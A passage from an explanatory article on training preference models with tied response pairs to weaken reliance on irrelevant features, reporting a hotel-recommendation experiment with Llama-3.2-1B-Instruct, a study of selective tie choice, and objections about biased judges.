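They also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better. In training, other details, such as street number and lobby size, had a correlation of 0.99 with the hotel's true value. The table gives the model's accuracy when that correlation continued, disappeared or reversed.

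| Training data | Continued | Disappeared | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% ties, small differences | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% ties, large differences | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Ties with large differences helped more under reversal than the same number of ties with small differences, as the equations predict. But the linear account does not explain why accuracy was higher when the correlation reversed than when it disappeared, because even a small positive weight on the irrelevant details should do more harm under reversal. The model may have learned to avoid those details slightly, or the two test sets may differ in difficulty.

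In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) studied which ties are worth adding. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both responses equally, so they chose the ties with the largest score gaps. In a similar hotel task with reversed correlations, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones. In another task, where the safer of two responses usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test, accuracy was 68.4% with the chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones.

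Some ties can make the problem worse. Suppose a model favours both length and emojis, and a tied pair consists of a long response without emojis and a short one with them. If the model scores the long response higher, training can close the gap by lowering the weight on length and raising the weight on emojis. In simulations with linear scores, the researchers' formula correctly identified the ties that increased reliance on irrelevant features.

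### Objections to tie training

One reader of Thornley and colleagues' post objected that weakening the correlation in the data is "somewhat like cheating".

The reply was that adding ties is especially easy because nobody has to name or measure the irrelevant features. The two responses in a tied pair only have to differ in them. Training with ties still requires the information that the hospital lacked, which here comes from a judge who can recognise equally good responses.

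Someone who can do that could perhaps also decide which of two nearly equal responses is slightly better, and train on that preference. Thornley and colleagues answer that irrelevant features are most likely to distort judgments when they are this close. If the judge leans towards longer responses, the slight preferences will favour length, and training on them will increase its weight.

Ties are also vulnerable to a biased judge. Another objection was that judges may see only what looks good. Suppose a judge calls two responses equal when x + ks is the same for both, where k measures the judge's bias. The differences between tied responses then satisfy x = −ks, and the model's score gap is (b − ka)s. Random labels push this gap to zero, so b becomes ka instead of 0 and the model learns the judge's bias.

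Thornley and colleagues accept that ties cannot make a model better than the best judgment available. Ties can still help if a careful judge picks them and hasty judges label the ordinary pairs, because the careful judge's k is smaller. None of the experiments tested this with real judges, and *Selective Tie Learning* leaves open how to build reliable ties for natural preference data.
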